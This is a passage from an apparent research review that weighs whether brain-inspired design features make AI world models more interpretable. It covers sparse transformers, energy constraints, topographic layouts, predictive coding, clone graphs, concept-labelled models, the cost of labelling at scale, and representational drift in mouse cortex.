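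In *Research Agenda* (September 2025), Ruthenis proposed building a readable world model from the start. A program would look for the shortest possible description of a huge, varied dataset, with length measured in the characters or bits needed to write it in a language people can read, such as Python. If many entries in the data involve cells, defining a cell once and referring back to it makes the description shorter. The result should be a hierarchy of definitions, each fairly simple for someone who understands the earlier ones. If the program needed a strange new language, it would have to define that language in Python too, and a simple definition would be shorter than a large table of unexplained weights.

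Ruthenis answers the objection that world models are inherently messy by pointing out that people can reason about their own world models. This is weak evidence because using a concept is easier than defining it, and Ruthenis concedes that some parts of human world models may be accessible only to intuition. The shortest program is also often less clear than a longer one, and Ruthenis expects some trouble with cryptic code.

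Earlier attempts to learn with symbols failed, but Ruthenis wants only the output to be symbolic, so a neural network could do the searching. Three problems remain. The program must learn an abstraction from many examples of its parts, which Ruthenis considers tractable. It must recognize the same abstraction in different data, as a person recognizes a familiar object from a new angle. It must also sort raw data into suitable sets of examples, and Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas for this. Ruthenis optimistically estimated the work would take three to five years. If it succeeded, the result could serve as the readable side of Byrnes's interface, or even replace the opaque model.

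### What separately trained networks share

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks improve, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. To test this, they took 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many of the ten neighbors the two models shared. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbors with vision models.

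In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that this agreement depends on having few items to choose from. With 1,024 items, an average of 13.5 percent of the ten neighbors matched, compared with about 1 percent by chance. With 15 million items, only 0.8 percent matched. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed on 35 to 62 percent under the same conditions.

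A small collection may contain only a few cars, so both models choose those. In a large one, the models agree less because the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues compared larger neighborhoods, always 1 percent of the collection, agreement stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

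Similarity scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that two unrelated networks score higher if their layers are wider. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for these effects by repeatedly shuffling which caption went with which picture and measuring how high the scores rose by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were neighbors, but not on how far apart they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also highlights this difference.

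The cat, dog and car example would still work without exact distances. Cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbors, and the car's nearest neighbor is the cat. In the unlabeled model, A and C are each other's nearest neighbors, and B's nearest neighbor is C, so C is the cat, A is the dog and B is the car. But Koepke and colleagues point out that the neighborhoods Gröger and colleagues tested were also about 1 percent of the collection, so this agreement, too, is about broad categories.

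Researchers disagree about whether better language models will continue to move closer to vision models. When Koepke and colleagues measured ability with reasoning tests, they found that the trend levels off for recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it continues if the captions are clean and informative, though language and vision models remain much less similar to each other than two models of the same kind.

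*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that similarity alone can't establish what a representation is about. The slipping cup that matched "cat" perfectly is an example. A label from matching would still need an experimental test.

### Translation without paired examples

Agreement between models is useful for labeling only if someone can find the match without already knowing it. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found such matches for text embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent whole passages. Their program, vec2vec, learned to translate one model's embeddings into another's from a million passages for each model, with no passages shared between the two sets.

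Training pushes the translated embeddings to be indistinguishable, as a group, from real ones. It also requires that translating an embedding to the other model's space and back returns the original, and that passages keep the same similarities to one another. When Jha and colleagues dropped either of these two requirements for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91 percent to about zero, so preserving the similarities was necessary but not sufficient.

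On text from the same source as the training data, mostly Wikipedia, the translation was closer to the correct embedding than to any other in a set of 8,192 between 82 and 100 percent of the time. Some of these pairs were easy because the two models shared an underlying design. On medical records, the figure ranged from 1 to 100 percent, depending on the pair. The translations preserved the meaning of "alveolar periostitis", a dental condition that never appeared in vec2vec's training data, so the method isn't limited to common concepts. But it needs a lot of data. Accuracy was about 1 percent with only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models, and 81 percent with 50,000.

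All the models had learned from human writing, so this is an easier test than matching a robot's world model to a language model. Matching pictures to text is closer to the robot case. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers averaged many pictures of each category and many descriptions of it, then matched the averages. This worked for many small sets of categories, but how well it worked depended greatly on which categories they chose, and they say there is no guarantee it will work for an arbitrary set. Agreement between vision and language models also fell as they shuffled the correct pairs, even when the networks were untrained. Some of the structure that matching relies on must therefore come from the pictures and text themselves.

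Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, matched individual pictures to captions without any paired examples. Their method sorts each collection into 30 clusters and matches the clusters by their relations. Starting from that first guess, it alternates between pairing individual items and rotating one model's space to fit the other's. On average, 15.4 percent of captions ranked above the correct one, or about 1,540 in a collection of 10,000. Random guessing would give 50 percent, and CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs, gives 0.06 percent. The method's accuracy is enough to tell an animal from a vehicle much of the time, but it would rarely identify a particular picture.

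Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, reduced the error to about 1 percent by combining seven vision models and three text models before matching. Matching one pair at a time failed in 68 of 105 attempts, while the combined method never failed. They warn that the score the matching method is designed to maximize can be high even when the matches are wrong. Comparing the result with matches from other pairs of models helped them detect such failures.

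These picture experiments mostly cover common concepts. The captions describe everyday scenes, and the test categories are mainly things like animals, food and vehicles. Yin and colleagues got poor results for types of aircraft and traffic signs, even when they used known pairs to fit the match.

The way a model learns also affects whether its concepts match. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports an error of 1.8 percent when aligning the vision model with a small text model that learned by predicting internal descriptions instead of words. A model that learned to predict the next token from the same texts could not be aligned with the vision model by the same method. Researchers therefore can't assume that a cortex-like learner would match a language model just because two networks of another kind match each other.

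### Brains as a test of convergence

The human brain is the best available example of a cortex-like learner. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains and networks converge on the same representation of reality, models should resemble the brain more closely when they are larger, or are trained on more tasks or on both images and text. Alexander Huth's brain maps already show some resemblance, because statistics about which words appear together predict activity across much of the cortex.

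Gröger and colleagues note that the choice of similarity measure can change which model looks most like the brain, and that a model with many dimensions can fit brain data well without being brain-like. Researchers usually give the person and the model the same words, so they know which brain activity belongs with which text. Such studies can show that a match exists, but not that anyone could have found it from the relations alone.

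The makers of an AI would also have paired examples, since they could show it pictures with captions. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues found that 100 pairs or fewer substantially improved their matches. But people can supply pairs only for things they already recognize. If the AI learned a new concept for some task, people would have to infer its meaning from its relations to concepts they had already matched, and a coarse match may not preserve those relations in enough detail.

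## Experiments that change one design feature and test readability

Matching starts with a finished model, but developers can also change a model's design before training. The cortex differs from a transformer in several ways that might affect readability. Each neuron connects to a tiny share of the others, firing uses energy, neighboring neurons often have similar functions, and higher areas may send predictions to lower ones. Researchers have built these features into artificial networks, usually one at a time.

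The best of these experiments compare two networks that differ in only one feature, so that feature is the likely cause of any difference in readability. A brain and a transformer differ in too many ways for such a comparison. But most of the networks are far smaller than a brain or a leading language model, and the benefits found in them may not hold at larger scale.

### Fewer connections

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron mixes information from many sources. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many channels, so training tends to store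 the concept in fewer places.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. They called the remaining parts a circuit. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

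The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model uses it. When the researchers deleted only the circuits, performance fell sharply.

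An explanation this detailed can predict mistakes. One model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two open brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should treat a long nested list as a simple one. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction, and the model made the mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

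A circuit explains what a weight does in one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many individual weights have a short description that works across all the text a model normally processes. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. For example, one weight mattered mainly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

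The researchers tested each rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, this had to recover at least 75 percent of the performance lost without the weight, while restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25 percent. In two sparse models, 15 percent and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights had a rule that passed reliably, compared with 1.5 percent and 0.4 percent in two dense models. The fairest comparison is between 9.6 and 1.5 percent, because those two models had the same architecture and were trained on the same collection of simple stories. Even in the most readable model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no rule that passed reliably.

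Sparse connections therefore help with labeling and, on simple tasks, help a great deal with explaining. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers also worked for about a day on each of the three circuits they examined closely, which they had chosen because they looked simple. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so it would be hard to find that circuit without a particular task in mind.

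The brain is proportionally much sparser than these models. With 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, an average neuron connects to roughly one in 74 million of the others. That is still about 1,200 connections, and anyone trying to explain what the neuron does has to account for all of them. Byrnes's graph is also unreadable, even though each node links to only about 100 others.

### Why a neuron's own axis can matter

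A plot of two neurons' activity has one axis for each neuron, and a point on it shows how active both are at a given moment. If the point moves along one neuron's axis whenever an object gets bigger, people can read the object's size from that neuron alone. If the point moves diagonally, both neurons carry information about size, and each may also carry information about something else, such as brightness.

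A transformer's main internal channel, the residual stream, is the list of numbers passed from layer to layer at each position in the text. Suppose the list is (3, 4), and a later step computes a weighted sum of it with the weights (2, 1), giving 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. If engineers rotated the list to (0, 5) and the weights in the same way to (1, 2), the result would still be 1 × 0 + 2 × 5 = 10.

Rotating everything that reads from or writes to the channel would leave the model's answers unchanged. In principle, then, the channel has no preferred axes, though the training procedure can favor some, and there is no reason to expect one entry in the list to stand for one thing. The neurons inside each layer do have preferred axes, because each neuron applies a rule to its own total, such as replacing a negative number with zero.

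Neurons in the cortex can't have negative firing rates, which limits how their activity can rotate. If a mixture of signals would otherwise go negative, the neuron needs a higher baseline firing rate, which uses more energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) showed that the limits on negative firing and energy use can favor neurons that each respond to only one factor.

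Suppose that size (s) and brightness (b) vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1, and that a neuron's energy cost is the average of its squared activity. Two neurons could represent them separately:

- neuron 1 = s + 1
- neuron 2 = b + 1

Each needs a baseline of 1 to stay at or above zero. Two other neurons could carry the same information in mixed form:

- neuron 1 = 0.8s − 0.6b + 1.4
- neuron 2 = 0.6s + 0.8b + 1.4

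These need a baseline of 1.4, because both parts of a mixture can reach their lowest values together. The variance of each neuron is 1/3 in both designs, so the total costs are

separate: 2 × (1/3 + 1²) ≈ 2.67

mixed: 2 × (1/3 + 1.4²) ≈ 4.59

Mixing uses 72 percent more energy. Whittington and colleagues proved a general version of this result for independent factors, assuming that each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant.

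They added that assumption in a correction, after a colleague found an error in the original proof. Without the assumption, the result is false. Suppose one neuron fires when a mixture of size and brightness is positive, and another fires when the same mixture is negative. Neither neuron needs a baseline, so mixing uses no extra energy. In their counterexample, four neurons of this kind use half as much energy as the best design that satisfies the assumption. Real neurons might use such a code, so the proof doesn't show that the cortex must give each factor its own neurons.

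Whittington and colleagues trained small networks on data that mixed six independent factors. Networks with non-negative activity and penalties on both activity and large weights developed a separate group of neurons for each factor. Removing any one of these constraints made the neurons mix the factors. On a standard set of images that also vary in six ways, networks with the constraints separated the factors about as well as methods designed for the purpose, and often better. They could still reconstruct the images accurately, so the separation did not come from discarding information.

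In deeper networks with more complicated data, only the later layers separated the factors. Separation also depends on what the learner experiences. In a simulation of a rat exploring a room where objects moved between tasks, some units represented the rat's location and others its position relative to the objects, as real cells do. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the location units shifted toward the objects and no longer represented location alone.

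*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) refines this condition. Two factors can be correlated and still get separate neurons, as long as their extreme values occur in every combination. A brand of tire and a style of hubcap could have separate neurons even if they usually appear together, if each sometimes appears without the other and both are sometimes absent.

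These constraints mainly help with labeling, because a single word is more likely to fit a neuron that responds to one factor. The theory also offers an explanation for the concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe, since it predicts separate neurons for separate categories. But even with an energy cost, people still have to find the right word for each neuron. The researchers recognized the six factors because they had put them in the data themselves.

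### Neighbors with similar jobs

Long connections take up space and energy in a brain, which may be why neurons with similar jobs tend to be close together. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a transformer with a similar layout. They arranged the 784 units at each step on a grid of 28 by 28 and gave the model a second goal in addition to predicting the next token:

total error = prediction error + 2.5 × spatial error

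spatial error = ½ × (1 − correlation between similarity and closeness)

Here, similarity is how much two units' activity rises and falls together, and closeness is one divided by their distance on the grid. If similar units are always close together, the correlation is near 1 and the spatial error is near 0. If position is unrelated to similarity, the error is ½.

The researchers compared this model, TopoLM, with an ordinary model that had no spatial error but was otherwise identical. They looked for clusters of units that preferred verbs or nouns, using a measure on which 1 means strong clustering and 0 means roughly none. TopoLM scored 0.48 and the ordinary model 0.11. Brain scans of people scored 0.96, but a scanner blurs the activity of neighboring neurons. Similar blurring raised TopoLM's score to 0.81 and the ordinary model's to 0.60, so a brain scan can make neurons seem more clustered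 than they are.

The clusters were also much clearer for concrete words than for abstract ones. With a different set of words, TopoLM scored 0.80 for concrete verbs and nouns and 0.23 for abstract ones. A layout like this might help someone find concrete concepts, such as a dog, but offer little help with abstract ones, such as honesty.

TopoLM lost little performance compared with the ordinary model. It scored 71 percent on a grammar test, where the ordinary model scored 76 percent, but did slightly better on a set of other language tasks, at 68 percent to 65. Its error in predicting the next token was about 4 percent higher.

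*Topoformer* (2025) describes the brain's spatial order as one way in which it is "more naïvely interpretable" than modern deep networks. The model gets its layout from local connections instead of a spatial error. When Rathi and colleagues tested it, its response to verbs and nouns varied smoothly across the grid, with a clustering score of 0.66. But only about 11 percent of its units responded significantly differently to verbs and nouns, so a smooth map doesn't guarantee clusters that mean anything to people.

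Layout doesn't necessarily make individual units cleaner, either. *TopoNets* (2025) points out that researchers can rearrange the units of a finished network so that similar ones are neighbors, without changing what the network represents. Layout mainly helps researchers locate concepts. Once they have found one unit that responds to verbs, they have a good idea where to look for more.

That advantage may not carry over to a newly trained model. The spatial error depends only on distances, so a map and its mirror image have the same error, and the verb cluster could form almost anywhere on the grid. To get clusters in predictable places, engineers would have to fix where some of the model's inputs arrive, as innate wiring from the eyes and ears does in the cortex.

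### Predictions from above

In predictive coding, a higher level of a network predicts the activity of the level below, which sends back the error. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) describes how this error quickly corrects the network's current guess about the world and gradually changes the weights.

For example, suppose a higher unit has an activity of 2 and predicts a lower unit's activity through a weight of 3, so the prediction is 6. If the lower unit's activity is 9, the error is 3. The network can remove the error by raising the higher unit's activity to 3, because 3 × 3 = 9. If similar errors keep occurring, learning will adjust the weight too.

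Top-down predictions could help people label units. A researcher could turn on one high-level unit, let the predictions run down to the pixels and look at the resulting image. But top-down predictions could also make the network's calculations harder to explain. In a simple feedforward network, people can trace a calculation from input to output. When signals travel in both directions, each unit's activity depends on the levels above and below it, and the network may need many rounds to settle.

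Rao and colleagues argue that AI would be easier to interpret if it had a more brain-like structure, with a hierarchy of world models, separate networks for choosing actions, and a memory for events. They propose a whole architecture, so their work doesn't show what predictive coding would contribute alone. They also regard next-token prediction as a form of predictive coding. If so, learning by prediction can't be enough to make a model readable, because transformers already learn this way and are still hard to read.

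The largest predictive-coding network so far is a 10-layer image classifier. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained it on the full ImageNet photograph collection. The correct category was missing from its top five guesses for 13.23 percent of the test images, compared with 12.2 percent for the same kind of network trained by backpropagation. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, trained networks with up to 128 layers, but on much simpler classification tasks.

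The ImageNet result is weak evidence about top-down prediction, because the predictions in that network run upward. During training, the network tries to reduce

½ × sum over layers of ‖activity of a layer − prediction from the layer below‖²

together with the error in its final answer. After training, it works like an ordinary feedforward network, so it has no top-down predictions for anyone to inspect. Kerjan and colleagues showed that a learning method from this family can reach nearly the accuracy of backpropagation on a large set of images. To show that it also makes a network more readable, someone would have to compare the units of the two networks, perhaps with the kind of rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested on new text. Without such a comparison, there is no good reason to credit predictive coding with an advantage at any of the three levels.

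### Discrete states in an explicit graph

Byrnes made his argument with a graph of numbered nodes, and researchers have built small learning systems that store what they learn in this form. One of these, the clone-structured cognitive graph, learns a map from a sequence of actions and observations, which is difficult because different places can look the same. A hotel guest who sees a red door could be on either of two floors, and has to remember how they got there to know which.

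The model solves this by having several copies, or clones, of each observation. *Space is a latent sequence* (2022) describes how learning can use different clones of the same observation in different contexts. In the hotel, one clone of "red door" might come to represent the door near the stairs, and another the door near the elevator. The model stores the probability that each action leads from one clone to another. It can learn this map from scratch. In *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments* (2023), the model starts from a random initialization, and after training the researchers keep only the states it needs.

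*Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) tested a version that learns from images in four environments. The learned graphs contained every connection in the true maps and gave the correct result of an action, such as moving one step, 97 to 100 percent of the time.

Such a graph can also reveal a rule. *Bridging Cognitive Maps* (2023) used a W-shaped maze in which an animal has to alternate between the left and right corridors, returning to the center each time. The model started with 20 clones for each observation. After training, the rule appeared in the graph as four states: one for the left corridor, one for the right and two for the center. The center has two states because the correct next move depends on which side the animal has just visited. A person can follow the cycle from one center state to the left, then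 to the other center state and on to the right.

At this scale, people can locate a place, say what a state stands for and explain how the model plans a route. The states have partial labels, since every clone of "red door" is named after what the agent sees, but the name doesn't distinguish one red door from another. Researchers can tell them apart by comparing the graph with a true map, which they wouldn't have for most of an AGI's knowledge. If the model sorts images into its own categories, people also have to look at the images to name the categories.

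Abstract concepts are a bigger problem. Honesty doesn't look like anything in particular, so there is no observation to name a state after. The graphs could also become very large. With 1,000 observations and 20 clones of each, a graph would have 20,000 states and 400 million possible transitions for every action. Many of those transitions would have zero probability, but a person would still have far more to read than four states in a maze.

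### Naming concepts during training

The company Guide Labs built a language model, Steerling-8B, in which some units have names before training starts. Those units get their meaning from text labeled with tens of thousands of human concepts, whereas Byrnes's thought assessors get theirs from a few innate signals, such as the taste of sugar.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built the list of concepts for *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* from 6.6 million documents, which they cut into 44 million short passages. A language model described the passages with about 500 million tags. They grouped similar tags and removed duplicates, which left more than 33,000 concepts, each with a name and a description. They then trained another model to mark which concepts appear in each passage of a much larger body of text.

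Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, explain how the names become attached to parts of the network. Before the model scores the possible next tokens, it turns its final list of numbers into an activation between 0 and 1 for each concept, then builds a new list from the concepts. Each concept adds to a token's score separately:

contribution = activation × (concept's direction · token's weights)

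Suppose the "law" concept has an activation of 0.9 and its direction supports the word "court" with a strength of 2. The concept then adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the score for "court". If "sports" has an activation of 0.5 and supports "court" with a strength of 1, it adds 0.5, for a total of 2.3. An engineer who sets the activation of "sports" to zero can predict that the score will fall to 1.8.

The marks show that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, but not at which word. The model therefore estimates a probability p for each token and combines them:

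P(concept appears in the passage) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If a passage has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, they combine to give 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6. If the passage is labeled "law", training pushes this number toward 1, so the unit reserved for law comes to respond to text about law.

Naming concepts in advance also avoids a problem with methods applied after training, such as sparse autoencoders. As Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) explains, people can divide an ordinary model's activity into directions in infinitely many ways, with no correct answer to check against. Concept labels give designers a reason to prefer one set of directions.

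But most of Steerling-8B's concepts didn't have names in advance. According to Guide Labs, the model has about 33,000 named concepts and about 100,000 that it formed on its own, plus a remainder that belongs to no concept. The company can often name a concept the model formed by looking at which words that concept makes more likely. One promotes British spellings, and another promotes the word for "you" in six languages. On the company's measure of coherence, the named concepts mostly scored around 0.35 to 0.45 and the others around 0.20 to 0.30.

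Guide Labs reports that the labels reduce performance only slightly. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The company also compared smaller models with and without the concept module, and found that the module caused a small loss that stayed fixed as the models grew. The module accounts for 4 percent of the model's parameters. These figures don't include the work of marking more than a trillion tokens of text with concepts.

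A unit's name can still leave out some of what the unit represents. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" unit that also carries hidden information about gender. Its effect on the output would still be exactly as calculated. They add training terms to discourage such hidden information, but they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. Nearly all of the computation happens in an ordinary transformer before the concept module. People can see that "law" contributed to a word and estimate which parts of the prompt activated it, but the steps between the prompt and that activation remain hard to follow.

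Researchers outside the company have begun to use the labels. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) examines how Steerling-8B became more overconfident on 45 medical prompts after it was given examples that encouraged action. The biggest changes were in general concepts about procedures and reasoning, not in medical ones. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B and an ordinary language model, and found that mechanistic methods could not correct errors despite near-perfect internal representations. A named unit is therefore not always a reliable way to change what a model does.

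Steerling-8B is nevertheless a counterexample to part of Byrnes's argument. Designers could reserve a unit for Alzheimer's disease, train it on text about the disease, and still let the network learn from scratch. They would need labeled examples, and for an AI that learned from cameras and its own movements, those would have to include recordings as well as text.

### Which features supply names

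The brain-like features mostly make units fewer, cleaner or easier to find, but don't name them. Clone graphs are a partial exception because their states get their names from observations, but this works only for things the agent can observe directly. The rules for individual weights in sparse transformers are also labels, but a language model had to write them after training. Only Steerling-8B's supervised concepts had names for abstract ideas from the start.

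Some of these features might work better together. Sparse connections or a penalty on energy use could help keep unrelated information out of a named unit, and a spatial layout could put new concepts near named ones that resemble them. Researchers would have to test such combinations, because their drawbacks might add up too.

| Design feature | Locating a concept | Labeling a unit | Explaining a use | Main cost or limit |
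|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse connections | Easier, with smaller circuits to search | Easier for some weights | Much easier on simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power |
| Non-negative activity with an energy cost | Easier if a concept has its own neurons | Easier, but supplies no names | Little direct evidence | Factors must vary separately, and the proof covers only linear codes |
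| Spatial layout | Easier, especially for concrete words | No clear gain | No clear gain | Slightly worse prediction, and each new model needs a new map |
| Top-down prediction | No demonstrated gain | No demonstrated gain | No demonstrated gain | Predictions in the largest network run upward |
| Discrete states in a graph | Easy in small environments | Partial names from observations | Easy in small environments | Many states, and no observation for abstract concepts |
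| Named concepts | Easy for about 33,000 concepts | Names supplied in advance for those, but not for about 100,000 others | Easier for the last step before the output | Needs a large amount of marked training data |

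## Scale and continual learning: what it costs to keep labels current

Design features such as sparse connections and named concepts can make a network easier to read at the moment someone studies it. Byrnes's main objections to relying on interpretability would still apply to a network with all of them, because those objections concern how much there is to read and how fast it changes.

In January 2026, he updated *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* with four objections. Some of what an AI learns may be impossible to put into words, like the thousands of habits that make a salesperson charming. If each entry takes careful study to understand, people can't get through millions of them. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning as it ran, so people would have to keep pausing it to study how its world model and desires had changed. And a company that kept pausing its AI would lose to a more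 careless competitor running 100,000 AGIs at full speed.

Byrnes supports interpretability research as one part of a safety plan, but he calls it a red herring to ask whether a brain-like AGI would be easier to read than a language model. A difference in readability could still matter if it made one of the four problems manageable.

### Ten million labels by hand

Suppose a person can label one node of Byrnes's 10-million-node graph per minute. A working year of 2,000 hours has 120,000 minutes, so labeling every node would take about 83 years. Checking the billion links at the same speed would take about 8,300 years. 1,000 people could finish the nodes in a month and the links in a little over eight years.

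One minute per node is optimistic, since OpenAI's researchers worked for about a day on each circuit they examined closely in their sparse models. If each node took an eight-hour day, labeling the graph would take one person 40,000 years.

Keeping up with changes would be harder still. Byrnes estimates five edits a second, which would add up to 5 × 60 × 60 × 16 = 288,000 edits over a 16-hour waking day. Checking each one for a minute would take 4,800 hours, so a single AI would need 600 people working eight hours a day. If 100,000 AIs were all learning different things, they would need 60 million people.

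Many edits would leave every label correct. If the strength of the link between a tire and a hubcap changed from 0.16209 to 0.16210, the two nodes would still stand for the same things. But a single lesson might change many links at once, as a training step does in an ordinary network. So 288,000 could be too high or too low an estimate of the daily work.

### What automation changes

Language models can already write labels for features inside other networks. Even if a labeling program were no faster than a person, a company could run many copies of it around the clock:

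| Task, at one minute per item | One person | 1,000 copies of a program |
|---|---|---|
| Label 10 million nodes | 83 working years | 7 days |
| Check 1 billion links | 8,300 working years | 1.9 years |
| Check one day's 288,000 edits | 2.4 working years | 4.8 hours |

Guide Labs has already used a language model to describe 44 million passages for Steerling-8B, more than four times the number of nodes. Labeling a node takes more work than describing a passage, because the program has to find what many examples have in common. Still, the number of nodes alone is no longer a strong objection.

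Automation also helps keep labels current as the AI changes. At one minute per edit, 200 copies of the labeling program could keep up with one AI. Byrnes asked Forch in 2026 how an automated inspector would work, and automatic labeling is a partial answer. But running 200 copies for each AI would be expensive, and they would make mistakes. If 99 percent of the labels were correct, 100,000 nodes would be mislabeled, including about 30 in a plan that involved 3,000 nodes.

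Automation helps less with entries that are hard to describe. Someone else may be able to describe a skill that its owner can't. A salesperson may be unable to explain their own habits, but someone who could record every unit in their brain might notice that one unit responds when a customer hesitates before naming a price. But the evidence from small networks favors Byrnes for now, since most of the nonzero weights in even the most readable sparse transformer had no reliable rule.

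### Neurons that change roles

In the brain, a label can become outdated even when an animal keeps doing the same thing, because what neurons respond to can gradually change. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, followed neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of five mice for about a month. This area helps turn what a mouse sees into movement. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze in which black or white walls at the start indicated which way to turn at the end. They had already learned the task almost perfectly. When the researchers suppressed activity in the same area in other mice, performance fell from about 85 percent correct to just above chance, so the task seems to depend on this area.

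On a given day, about 29 percent of the active neurons carried information about which kind of trial the mouse was on. Only about 2 percent did so on every day the researchers could identify them. After about 20 days, a neuron clearly related to the task or the mouse's behavior was more likely to have lost or changed that relationship than to have kept it. A label such as "black walls, turn right" would have been wrong for many neurons within weeks.

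Neurons rarely switched their preference from one kind of trial to the other. More often, they gained or lost a preference, so a decoder trained on one day still worked better than chance more than a week later.

Drift was more severe in the part of the cortex that deals with smell. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days, and only 2.8 percent kept stable responses to the test odors. A decoder that used activity from just after the first sniff was right 74 percent of the time on the first day but only 33 percent by day 32, when guessing would have given 25 percent. Other mice learned that one odor came with a shock, and they kept trying to escape from that odor even though the neural response to it drifted as fast as the rest. Daily exposure to an odor more than halved the rate of drift,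 but only while the exposure continued.

Responses are steadier in some areas. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports fairly stable responses over months in the bulb, which sends smell signals to this part of the cortex. Some of the measured drift may also have other causes. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes part of it to changes in how an animal takes in a scene.

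An artificial cortex might not drift in the same way. In some brain areas, only a small fraction of synapses last for weeks, but software can keep a connection unchanged indefinitely. If drift is mostly a side effect of living tissue, an AI could avoid it. Schoonover and colleagues instead regard drift as a hallmark of a system that continually learns and overwrites itself. If they are right, a brain-like AGI would probably drift too. Driscoll and colleagues found that teaching two of their mice new cues sped up change within a session but not from day to day, which suggests that new learning was not the main cause of the drift.

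### Relations that outlast the neurons

The neurons that represent a place can change while the relations between places stay the same. Suppose two neurons have these activities at three places in a maze:

| Place | Neurons 1 and 2, first week | Neurons 1 and 2, sixth week |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| B | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| C | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |

Neuron 1 was most active at A and is now most active at C, so its old label is wrong. But the distance between A and B is still 1, and between A and C it is still about 3.6. Researchers could use these distances to update the labels, much as a computer can find the cat, the dog and the car from distances alone. They could also take the mouse back to place A and record again.

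*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (Peters, Hope and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in six mice that ran around a figure-eight maze over 47 days. The researchers recorded more than 110,000 neurons in four areas of the cortex. The correlation between the activity at the same place in two sessions was 0.47 for neighboring sessions and 0.12 for the most distant ones. For each session, the researchers also measured how similar the activity was between each pair of 36 places. These similarities hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between sessions. Rotating or reflecting one session's activity to fit another's raised their correlation from 0.33 to 0.98, compared with 0.50 for shuffled data.

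A world model has far more than 36 entries, and the relations between entries don't always last. Schoonover and colleagues tested very different odors and found that the relations between the neurons' responses to them changed gradually, along with the responses themselves. Places in a maze may be an easier case, because neighboring places look alike and always follow one another.

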